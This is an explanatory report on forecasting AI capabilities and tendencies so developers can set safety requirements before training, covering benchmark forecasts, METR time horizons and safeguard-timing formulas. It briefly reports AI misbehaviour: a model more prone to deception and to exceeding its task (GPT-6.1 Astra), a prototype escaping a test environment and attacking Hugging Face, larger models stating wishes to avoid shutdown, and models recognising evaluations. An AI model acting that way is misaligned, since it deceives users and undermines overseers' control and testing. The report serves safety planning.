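Suppose a developer estimates that its next model has a 90% chance of having one skill required for a hazard, a 60% chance of having another and a 10% chance of having a third. The chance of the hazard is then at most 10%, however the skills are related. The developer can focus its forecasting on the third skill, since that estimate sets the upper limit. The rule gives no lower limit, because a model could have all three skills and still fail at the whole task.

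The weak point is the claim that a skill is required. This claim is fairly safe for a model acting alone, because an agent that can't keep track of a plan for more than an hour can't carry out a week-long deception. Apollo Research's own example is *scheming*, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims. The claim is less safe for misuse, because a person may supply whatever the model lacks. A trained biologist could choose the DNA pieces without the model's help, and someone else could use specialised software for that step. So in the virus case the ceiling holds only for a particular kind of user, and a developer would need a separate list of skills for each kind.

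### Forecasting what agents can do

Apollo Research also published a forecast of when AI models would gain hazard-related skills, in a 2025 paper by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues. The paper uses three benchmarks that require a model to act over many steps. SWE-bench Verified tests models on real bugs in software projects, Cybench on hacking puzzles, and RE-Bench on AI research problems, where a score of 1 matches a human expert.

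The method has two stages. The first fits a straight line from a model's release date $x$ to its Elo rating $z$, a score that comes from people comparing two models' answers and voting for the better one. The second fits an S-shaped curve from that rating to the benchmark score $y$:

$$z = cx + d, \qquad y = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(ez + f)}}$$

where $c$, $d$ and $f$ are fitted constants, as is the $e$ that multiplies $z$ (the other $e$ is the usual 2.718). When the team tried this on older results from 38 models, with six question-based benchmarks, the typical error for the best models was 9.5 percentage points. Going straight from date to score gave 12.5 points.

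Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed about 33% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with the team's own basic agent software and 62.2% with the best public software, so the team forecast scores for basic agents and the best available ones separately. The table compares the forecasts with scores that developers and the benchmark's maintainers had published by January 2026.

| Benchmark | Agent | Forecast for January 2026 | Published score |
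|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Basic | 54% | About 74% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Best available | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Basic | 55% | No close match |
| Cybench | Best available | 66% | 76.5%, with ten attempts per puzzle |
| RE-Bench | Basic | 0.73 | No close match |

Both SWE-bench scores are from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the Cybench score is from its Claude Sonnet 4.5. The SWE-bench forecast for the best agents was about six points too high, which is good for a prediction made almost a year ahead. The team also expected the best agents to reach 90% around March 2026, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview that April. The Cybench forecast looks too low, but the comparison is loose because the reported score allowed ten attempts at each puzzle, which makes solving it easier.

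The forecast for basic agents was 20 points too low. The team had described it as conservative and warned that it did not account for the new reasoning models. By 2026, a model with very simple software could do what had once required elaborate software. A developer that had based its safeguards on the basic agent forecast would have expected a score of 90% in January 2028.

All of these forecasts still only predict benchmark scores. Hacking puzzles have a known solution and a marker to find, while a real company's network has neither. The network also has careless staff and forgotten machines, though, which can make it easier to attack. OpenAI might have learned from a good Cybench forecast that its 2026 prototype would be *able* to break out of a weak test environment, but not that the model would go on to attack Hugging Face, because that also depended on the model's tendencies.

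### Predicting tendencies

A capability usually improves as a developer adds compute, and the forecaster has to estimate how fast. A tendency can strengthen or weaken. More training might make a model better at recognizing forbidden actions, or more likely to take them to finish a task. Post-training can also reverse a trend.

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic (2022) looked for trends with model size. They used language models to write large sets of test questions, then tested models of up to 52 billion parameters on them. Larger models were more likely to repeat a user's opinions back and to give answers expressing desires, such as to gain more resources or avoid being shut down. The researchers measured this trend across existing models, mostly from the models' statements about themselves. They didn't use it to forecast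 a larger model's behaviour and then train that model to check the forecast.

Jones and colleagues (2025) did make forecasts that they could check, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They tested a model on a limited number of questions and predicted the risk of rare bad behaviour, such as helping with a dangerous chemical, across up to a thousand times as many questions. This helps a developer decide whether to release a model, because a test of a few thousand questions can easily miss behaviour that millions of users will run into. But the method extrapolates from a small test of an existing model to a large number of users. A developer writing requirements before training would need to extrapolate from small models to a large one.

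No published study seems to have used a planned frontier model's scale to predict how often it would deceive its users or exceed its authorised task, and then checked the prediction against the finished model's behaviour. Until one does, the simplest forecast is that the next model will behave much like the last one.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

That forecast failed at OpenAI in September 2026. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra early in the month and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. OpenAI expected the new model to be much better at handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. It "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

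The problem with Astra 6.1 was how it tended to behave. According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model scored poorly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more inclined to go beyond what it was supposed to do in pursuit of a task.

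OpenAI had a standard for the model and applied it at some commercial cost. A developer can write this sort of requirement before training without any forecast, because the acceptable amount of deception doesn't depend on how capable the model turns out to be. But OpenAI evidently lacked a way to know that this model would fail. If it had known, it could have changed the training, or at least not planned an October launch. The public accounts don't give the pass mark or explain what in the training caused the failure, so outsiders can't tell whether earlier tests would have caught it.

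A standard that takes effect at release doesn't cover harm during testing. A developer could run the same alignment tests on early checkpoints. Jackson says OpenAI had recently paused development of other models over similar concerns.

A standard for a tendency also needs a great deal of testing. If a model takes no unauthorised action in $n$ independent test tasks, then with 95% confidence the true rate is below about

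$$\frac{3}{n}$$

so 3,000 clean tests support a claim of less than one in 1,000. For a model that carries out a million tasks a day, that would still allow up to 1,000 unauthorised actions daily. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use. Apollo Research warns that some models can tell when they are in an evaluation, which undermines the result.

### Hazards nobody has a test for

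OpenAI's list of things to test for included deception, but some hazards won't be on anyone's list when training begins. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), by Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic, describes this problem. Loss falls predictably with scale, so companies can be fairly sure of getting a better model, which encourages them to invest. But specific abilities can appear abruptly, and nobody can list them in advance.

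Only part of the argument depends on sudden jumps in scores, some of which are artefacts of the metric. The rest is that an ability may go unnoticed until someone happens to ask for it, because people can type anything into a language model. Even if every ability improved smoothly, a developer could plot only the ones it had thought to measure.

Likewise, Pachocki forecast new capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but didn't say what they would be. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, on OpenAI's loss chart: "Not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where". That is a little unfair to OpenAI, which did predict part of GPT-4's coding score, though coding was a known ability with an existing test. Nobody seems to have predicted a specific new hazard and the loss at which it would appear.

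A developer can't write a requirement like "if the model can do X, apply safeguard Y" without specifying the capability X. It can still use the loss as a trigger, for example by tightening containment and slowing down whenever a run's loss is heading below 0.70. But the hazard would be unspecified, so it would be hard to decide how strong the containment should be.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, analysts currently identify extreme risks either by starting from a disaster and asking how AI might contribute to it, or by starting from a model's abilities and asking how they could cause harm. Some developers also look for risks outside their current lists by studying how people use released models and by consulting experts from other fields. The main lists still cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously.

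### How car engineers treat unknown hazards

ISO 21448 (2022), the car industry's standard for the safety of the intended functionality, assumes that engineers' list of hazards is incomplete. For example, an automatic braking system in full working order might mistake a cyclist painted on the back of a van for a real one and brake hard on a motorway. The engineers may not have anticipated this situation.

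The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the engineers know about them. Engineers can handle known hazardous scenarios through ordinary analysis, by changing the design or restricting where the system operates and then testing the result. The standard asks them to search for unknown hazardous scenarios by driving long distances on varied roads, generating random combinations of conditions in simulation and monitoring cars after sale. The aim is to make the remaining risk acceptably small, without claiming to eliminate it.

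An engineer can decide in advance how much to search, without knowing what the hazardous surprises would be. If the acceptable rate is one hazardous surprise per million kilometres, the 3/$n$ rule above requires about three million kilometres without one.

A developer could write a similar requirement before training. It might commit to a certain number of hours of open-ended testing by people from many professions, followed by release to a small group, with wider release only once new kinds of harm have become rare. Statisticians have a way to measure "rare" here, the Good–Turing estimate. If a team has reviewed $n$ conversations and $n_1$ kinds of harm have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next conversation will contain a kind nobody has seen yet is roughly

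$$\frac{n_1}{n}$$

Suppose reviewers read 100,000 conversations and find 40 kinds of harm that occur only once. The chance that the next conversation contains a kind of harm they haven't seen is then about 0.04%. In a service with a million conversations a day, around 400 a day should contain a new kind of harm, at least at first. The developer can decide before training whether 400 is too many.

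This works better for cars than for models. The estimate counts kinds of harm without regard to severity, and one unseen kind might be worse than all the others together. It also assumes that future use will resemble past use. Roads change slowly, but a model's users get new tools every month, and some users are looking for whatever testers missed. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road, but not deliberate abuse, so it would not cover a poisoner or a would-be bioterrorist.

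The search for hazards also takes place after the system exists. This is acceptable for a carmaker because a prototype on a test track endangers few people, and the carmaker can recall or update the cars it has sold. A developer that serves a model from its own computers is in a similar position if it contains the model during testing, but a developer that publishes the weights has to finish the search before doing so.

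## How accurate past capability forecasts were

Planning safeguards that take years to build requires a forecast of what models will be able to do by a given date, based on either expert judgement or an extrapolated trend. Enough forecasts of both kinds have now reached their target dates to assess their accuracy, and most underestimated what models could do.

### Predictions made by people

The largest error was in one of the oldest forecasts. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers were asked when AI would solve an open mathematics problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. The median answer was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, on the equations that describe fluid flow.

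Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that survey and scores 18 months of more recent forecasts. Many are Todd's own, from LEAP, a forecasting panel Todd joined in August 2025. FrontierMath is a benchmark of very hard maths problems with known answers, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Outcome | Error |
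|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves a Millennium-class problem around 2054 | Solution published in September 2026 | About 28 years too slow |
| Todd, 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 | Too low |
| Todd, 2025 | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Too low |
| Most forecasters | AI completes three-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | April 2026 | About eight months too slow |
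| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too low |

Todd expected faster progress than most of the panel and also forecast a score of 97% on FrontierMath for 2030. Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and advances they expected within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

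Todd gives two main reasons for forecasting too low. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last, so Todd often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd underrated small gains when scores were still low. If a score doubles from 2% to 4%, a forecaster who adds two points per period expects 10% three periods later, while one who keeps doubling it expects 32%.

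These misses are partly related, because anyone who doubted the faster trend would have underestimated maths, coding and revenue together. If the same forecasters raise their estimates and progress then slows in 2027, they could be too high on every measure.

Some forecasts have been too high. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI soon automates AI research, forecast a score of 85% on the SWE-bench test of software bugs by that August. A commenter in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread, noted that the actual score was about 75%. Another commenter noted that one of the scenario's growth curves had models completing four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5, released in August, reached that success rate only on 25-minute tasks. Models reached three hours the following April, so the curve was too fast by months, a much smaller error than that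 of the mathematics survey, which was too slow by decades. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed.

### Virology experts and a test that AI had already passed

*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Most said after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 matched that team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

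AI had surpassed ordinary specialists, a lower bar than beating the top team, even earlier. SecureBio helped to create the test, and its *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that models had begun to surpass experts about a year before its researchers checked. Some of the delay therefore came from measurement, because nobody had run a test that forecasters could have used to see where AI stood.

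The experts' mistake about timing also affected their risk estimates. The median expert put the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3% for 2028, or 1.5% if AI could match the top team by early 2026. AI already could, so by the experts' own figures the risk was five times their baseline.

The forecasters also expected safeguards to reduce the risk substantially. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, their median risk estimate was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if companies prevented users from getting around their models' refusals and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk if they were in place in time. The risk estimates are judgements about an event too rare to test them, so only the timing forecast can be scored.

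Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help beginners in a laboratory. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the results of the 153-person trial. The forecasters also overestimated how well participants would do without AI, expecting 12% of them to complete the three core tasks when about 7% did. So people have underestimated how soon models would do well on a virology test and overestimated what a novice could then do with them. These errors partly offset each other in an estimate of risk, but a safety planner can't rely on that, because models improve every few months while novices' skills stay the same.

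### METR's time horizon

Most benchmarks last only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right, which makes it hard to draw a long trend line. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a scale that could outlast them. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time people needed:

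$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human working time and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The *time horizon* $h$ is the length of task that the model completes half the time. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, was 25 minutes. Together these imply a $\beta$ of about 0.8 and roughly a one-in-four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

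The time horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that when agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people. The people whose times set the task lengths are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who knew the project might need much less time.

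In March 2025, METR first estimated that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., November 2026) estimated 3.6 months. Forecasts that extrapolate from these different doubling times diverge quickly.

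| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3-fold | 11-fold |
| 135 days | 6.5-fold | 42-fold |
| 3.6 months | 10-fold | 102-fold |

If a developer planned a two-year building project using the first row, but the last row turned out to be right, it would face models with a horizon nine times as long as it had prepared for.

Forecasters who knew about the trend have still missed in both directions. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. The best measured horizon was then about five hours. Within weeks METR estimated 12 hours for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, and by early March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). A year earlier, Greenblatt had overestimated progress, thinking that models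 might reach eight hours by August 2025, when the best reached little more than two.

### Long tasks and tasks that need judgement

METR's estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had too few tasks that were difficult for the model, so it could barely distinguish a horizon of one working day from one of more than a working week. By May 2026, METR was warning that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable, so Cotra's forecast of 24 hours could have come true without anyone being able to confirm it.

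Adding longer tasks helps only if their human completion times are known. In the January 2026 version of its test, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The estimated growth rate is therefore more reliable than the estimated horizons, unless METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't check.

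The difficulty of a task for a model doesn't rise in proportion to the time it takes a human. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the rapid early growth in horizons may come from models moving through the 2-to-30-minute range. GPT-5 was already past that range in August 2025, so this effect can't explain the growth since then.

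The larger caveat is that METR's original tasks have clear instructions and results that a program can check, which also makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. The November update added work that needs judgement, and the models did poorly on it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

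Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolated horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published on their own research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about a year and a half of progress. If the gap stayed constant, real work would lag the benchmark trend by that long. Naam finds that the gap is widening, so the lag may grow.

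Which trend to use depends on the hazard. An attacker trying to break into a computer system knows at once whether an attempt worked, so hacking resembles the tasks on which the horizon grows fastest. Someone growing a virus may wait days to find out that a step failed, and may not learn why. A developer that applied the slower real-world trend to both would probably be late with its safeguards against hacking.

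### Anthropic's faster progress since October 2025

A capability index such as the ECI doesn't depend on any single test, so it takes longer to saturate. The ECI has kept rising at the faster rate it reached in 2024, and Anthropic's version, the AECI, has since shown a second break in its trend.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 until then, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the figure were near 1.3 or 3 times.

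On the AECI alone, the ratio was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When models from all developers were included, the ratio was 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

This kind of ratio also depends on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units, as a thermometer does. A time horizon that doubles every seven months is an accelerating curve when plotted in hours but a straight line on a logarithmic chart. "Twice as fast" therefore means that AECI points are accumulating twice as fast, not that a model's ability to do harm is growing at double the rate.

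It is also unclear whether the slope changed at all. Anthropic introduced Mythos, a more capable family of models, during this period, and one large jump can look like acceleration. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with the same slope before and after it, but says that the unreleased models rule this out. The LessWrong user dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits well.

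The choice of model changes the forecast. The AECI has been rising by about 29 points a year, compared with about 15 before. Over the next two years, it would rise 58 points under METR's central estimate, about 50 under a model with a jump and a slope 1.63 times the old one, and 30 under a model with a jump and the old slope.

### Disagreement over the cause

METR attributes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, to AI systems doing research, though it calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. METR also says much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had more than one plausible interpretation.

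The main rival explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic began using large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning a year after OpenAI did. This fits the timing and would help explain why the ratio falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since some of them had already sped up during the baseline period. It fits less well with METR's finding that the causes have shifted since late 2025, but outsiders can't see the evidence for that finding.

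As with OpenAI's loss, the two explanations imply different forecasts. If the cause is catching up on reinforcement learning, the pace should eventually level off or slow. That may not happen soon, since the faster pace that began with reasoning models in 2024 has lasted two years. AI-assisted research could keep raising the pace, but Cotra points out that each improvement takes more work to find than the last, so AI has to speed researchers up by more and more to maintain the current pace.

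Few people predicted the acceleration, whatever its cause. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected much acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Greenblatt's forecasts were too high for 2025 and too low for 2026.

Even Anthropic had trouble measuring how much AI was speeding up its own research. Its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from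 automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Late safeguards and changes of slope

Overestimates waste money and inconvenience people. A developer that had believed the *AI 2027* forecast for SWE-bench would have prepared for stronger coding models a few months too early. One that overestimated AI's help in the laboratory might train its model to refuse questions that vaccine researchers need answered. Repeated false alarms could also make managers reluctant to pay for the next safeguard. But a developer can relax a filter in an afternoon once tests show it is too strict.

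When a forecast underestimates capabilities, developers who rely on it add safeguards late. If a company had accepted the virology forecast in early 2025 and scheduled its biological safeguards for 2030, its models would have outperformed the experts for five years without those safeguards. If someone had stolen the weights during that time, the safeguards would never have applied to the stolen copy.

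When a safeguard takes a long time to build, forecasting the wrong rate of progress is worse than forecasting from the wrong starting point. Suppose that in October 2025 a developer expected a hazardous capability to appear 30 AECI points above its best model. At 15 points a year, the developer would have two years, so it might plan to finish the safeguard in 18 months, with six to spare. At 29 points a year, the capability would arrive in just over 12 months, and the safeguard would be more than five months late.

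If the developer had instead got the slope right but placed its current model five points too low, its forecasts would be about two months behind, however far ahead it was planning. With the wrong slope, the forecast is 7 points too low after six months and 28 points too low after two years. A safety margin based on how far past models were from the old trend line can cover the first kind of error, but the second soon exceeds it.

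Recognising that a trend has changed also takes time. METR published its finding in November 2026, more than a year after the change, even though it had access that outsiders rarely get. By then, a developer that had started a two-year building project in October 2025 would have been halfway through it, on a schedule based on the old trend.

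## Turning an uncertain forecast into a requirement

A developer can't wait for the trend to settle before it starts building a safeguard. It can start early enough to absorb a forecast error of a chosen size. Let $H$ be the capability threshold on some index, $g$ the yearly growth of the best model's score, $T$ the lead time in years, $\sigma$ the typical forecast error and $z$ a number that sets how cautious the developer wants to be. Work should start when its best current model reaches

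$$S = H - gT - z\sigma$$

The term $gT$ is how far models are expected to advance while the work goes on, and $z\sigma$ is a margin in case they advance further. If forecast errors follow a bell curve, $z = 0$ leaves a 50% chance that models reach the threshold before the safeguard is ready. A $z$ of 1.28 lowers that chance to 10%, 1.64 to 5% and 2.33 to 1%.

Suppose a developer decides that a model scoring 195 on the ECI would need a safeguard that takes nine months to build. Then $H = 195$ and $T = 0.75$. Take $\sigma = 4$ and $z = 1.64$, and let the best current model score 174.

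| Growth, points a year | Start point | Position at a score of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 177.9 | About three and a half months left |
| 16.6 | 176.0 | About six weeks left |
| 28 | 167.4 | Nearly three months late |

The first rate is the ECI's pace since reasoning models appeared. The second is the figure Ivanov cites from Epoch AI for the same frontier. The difference between these two estimates of one trend is enough to use up half of the time left. The third rate is double the first, because METR thinks such a doubling may have happened at Anthropic.

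If the developer starts work on the safeguard today and models improve at the slow rate, it can expect them to score 184.5 when the safeguard is ready, with a 0.4% chance that the safeguard is late. At the fast rate, the expected score is exactly 195 and the chance of being late is 50%. Even if the developer gives the fast rate only a 10% chance of being right, the combined risk of being late is just over 5%.

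Because a wrong growth rate does more damage over a longer lead time, $\sigma$ should grow with $T$. If $\sigma_0$ is the error the developer would make even with the right growth rate, and $s$ is the uncertainty in that rate, the total error is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\sigma_0^2 + (sT)^2}$$

Part of $\sigma_0$ is measurement error. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. With $\sigma_0 = 4$ and $s = 5$, the total error is 5.5 points for a safeguard that takes nine months and 15.5 for one that takes three years. If scores rise 14 points a year, the start point for the three-year safeguard falls to about 128, close to what GPT-4o scored on Anthropic's version of the index in 2024. For a secure building, the formula therefore mostly shows that the developer should have started already.

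It also assumes that the developer always knows its current score, but the score changes only when a new model is ready to test. If that happens every four months, the developer should add four months to $T$. This lowers the start point at the slow rate to 173.3, so a developer at 174 is late at every rate in the table.

### Weighing the costs

The choice of $z$ looks technical, but it depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a planned model crosses the threshold, $L$ the cost of not having the safeguard if it does, and $C$ the cost of a safeguard that turns out to be unneeded. The developer should require the safeguard when

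$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If adding a safeguard too late is twenty times as bad as adding one that isn't needed, the break-even probability is 5%, which corresponds to $z = 1.64$. If it is a hundred times as bad, the break-even probability is 1%. A planned model with a forecast score of 190 and an error of 4 has about an 11% chance of reaching 195. That is high enough to require the safeguard if being late is twenty times as bad, but not if it is only eight times as bad, because the break-even probability is then 12.5%.

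People dispute $p$ because they disagree about growth and about what the threshold means. Nobody has shown that a model at 195 can do something that a model at 190 can't. Anthropic had this problem with its own thresholds. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an account of the company's February 2026 policy change, describes a "zone of ambiguity" in which models pass the readily available biology tests, but the evidence still doesn't make a strong public case that the risk is high.

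$L$ is even less certain. The Frontier Model Forum notes that Britain's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. But $L$ is the *expected* harm, so estimating it requires multiplying such a figure by the chance that an attacker uses the model and succeeds. If that chance could be ten times higher or lower than the central guess, a break-even probability of 5% could be anywhere from 0.5% to 50%.

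Competitors affect $L$ too. If another company already offers an equally dangerous model without the safeguard, adding the safeguard to this model prevents less harm. Google writes in its framework, which the Forum quotes, that the "social value" of some measures is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". This is true, but every developer can make the same argument while waiting for the others to act.

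The burden of an unneeded safeguard ranges from slightly annoyed customers to a postponed training run. People who expect great benefits from AI will consider a postponement very harmful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down even though he thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The developer also bears $C$ itself, while most of $L$ would fall on the public, so a company that counts only the effects on itself will set the break-even probability too high.

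A developer can't settle these disputes with a formula, but it can choose its cost ratio before seeing the forecast, when it can't yet tell which ratio would allow the training run to go ahead. Ziosi and colleagues place the criteria for acceptable risk in the planning stage of risk management, before anyone has identified or estimated a particular risk.

### Four ways to write the requirement

The planned model described earlier has a forecast score of 190, with an error of 4, and the threshold is 195. The developer could write the requirement for the median forecast or for an upper bound, defined here as the score the model has a 5% chance of exceeding. It could also make the requirement depend on what the finished model can do, or limit the training run so that the upper bound stays below the level the developer has analysed.

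| Form | What the developer does before the run | If the model scores 188 | If the model scores 197 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, 190 | Builds nothing | Saves the money | Is up to nine months late |
| Upper bound, 196.6 | Builds the safeguard | Has an unneeded safeguard | Is ready |
| Conditional | Agrees on the trigger and the safeguard | Saves the money | Holds the model back while it builds the safeguard |
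| Limited run | Shrinks the run until the forecast is at most 188.4 | Has a weaker model than it planned | Is unprepared, but this has only about a 2% chance of happening |

The median forecast is a poor basis for a requirement unless overestimating a model's capabilities is about as bad as underestimating them, because half of all models will exceed a well-calibrated median. The upper bound is better suited to safeguards that take a long time to put in place and can't be added later, such as the security of the weights. But a developer unsure of its forecast then has to prepare for almost anything, and someone who doesn't want to pay for that has an incentive to report a narrower range.

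Company policies usually use conditional requirements. The Frontier Model Forum says this structure avoids both investing in safeguards too early and putting them in place too late. That is true only if the trigger comes at least one lead time before the danger. A test on the finished model gives no warning, so the developer would have to hold a dangerous model on its servers for nine months, with the weights as poorly protected as before. Moving the trigger down to the start point $S$ fixes this. "If our best model reaches 178, we start building" is still a conditional requirement, but it now depends on a forecast.

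Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, points out that conditional commitments suit people with very different beliefs about the pace of AI progress, since everyone can agree on what to do if a capability appears. It adds that these commitments rely on accurate evaluations. A developer must be able to show that its model lacks the capability. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, observes that companies justify releasing models partly by putting upper bounds on their risk, and warns that the benchmarks that could provide them are running out.

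### Stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic faced this problem in the spring of 2025. Its policy tied stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that ASL-3 also applies when the company hasn't yet determined that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold. Anthropic must therefore show that a model is safe before using weaker protections, so the policy works like an upper bound applied to test results.

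Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was far enough below the capability threshold not to need AI Safety Level 3 protections. But it had improved on tasks that stand in for biological weapons work, and Anthropic expected later models to approach or cross the threshold. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to apply these protections to its next frontier model even if it had not determined that they were necessary. It wanted them ready before they might be required, and it expected to need practice in running them.

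Claude Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the weapons-related tasks, and some outside testers reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic still could not tell whether the model had crossed the threshold. It released the model in May under the stricter protections, kept testing, and said it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. It did not apply them to Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller improvement released at the same time, because that model's results were not close to the threshold.

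In the cost comparison, $C$ was modest here. The filters added what Anthropic called moderate computing costs and would sometimes block legitimate questions. But Anthropic also learned to operate the filters and found ways around them that it could then close. This experience makes an unneeded safeguard less wasteful if the developer will need it for the next model anyway.

Opus 4 is a good precedent for safeguards that take months to build. Anthropic made the decision between one model and the next, and its researchers had already published the filtering method in January. The security measures included more than 100 controls, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, but they were aimed mainly at non-state attackers. Three months' notice would not have been enough to build protection against the most capable states.

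### Limiting the run

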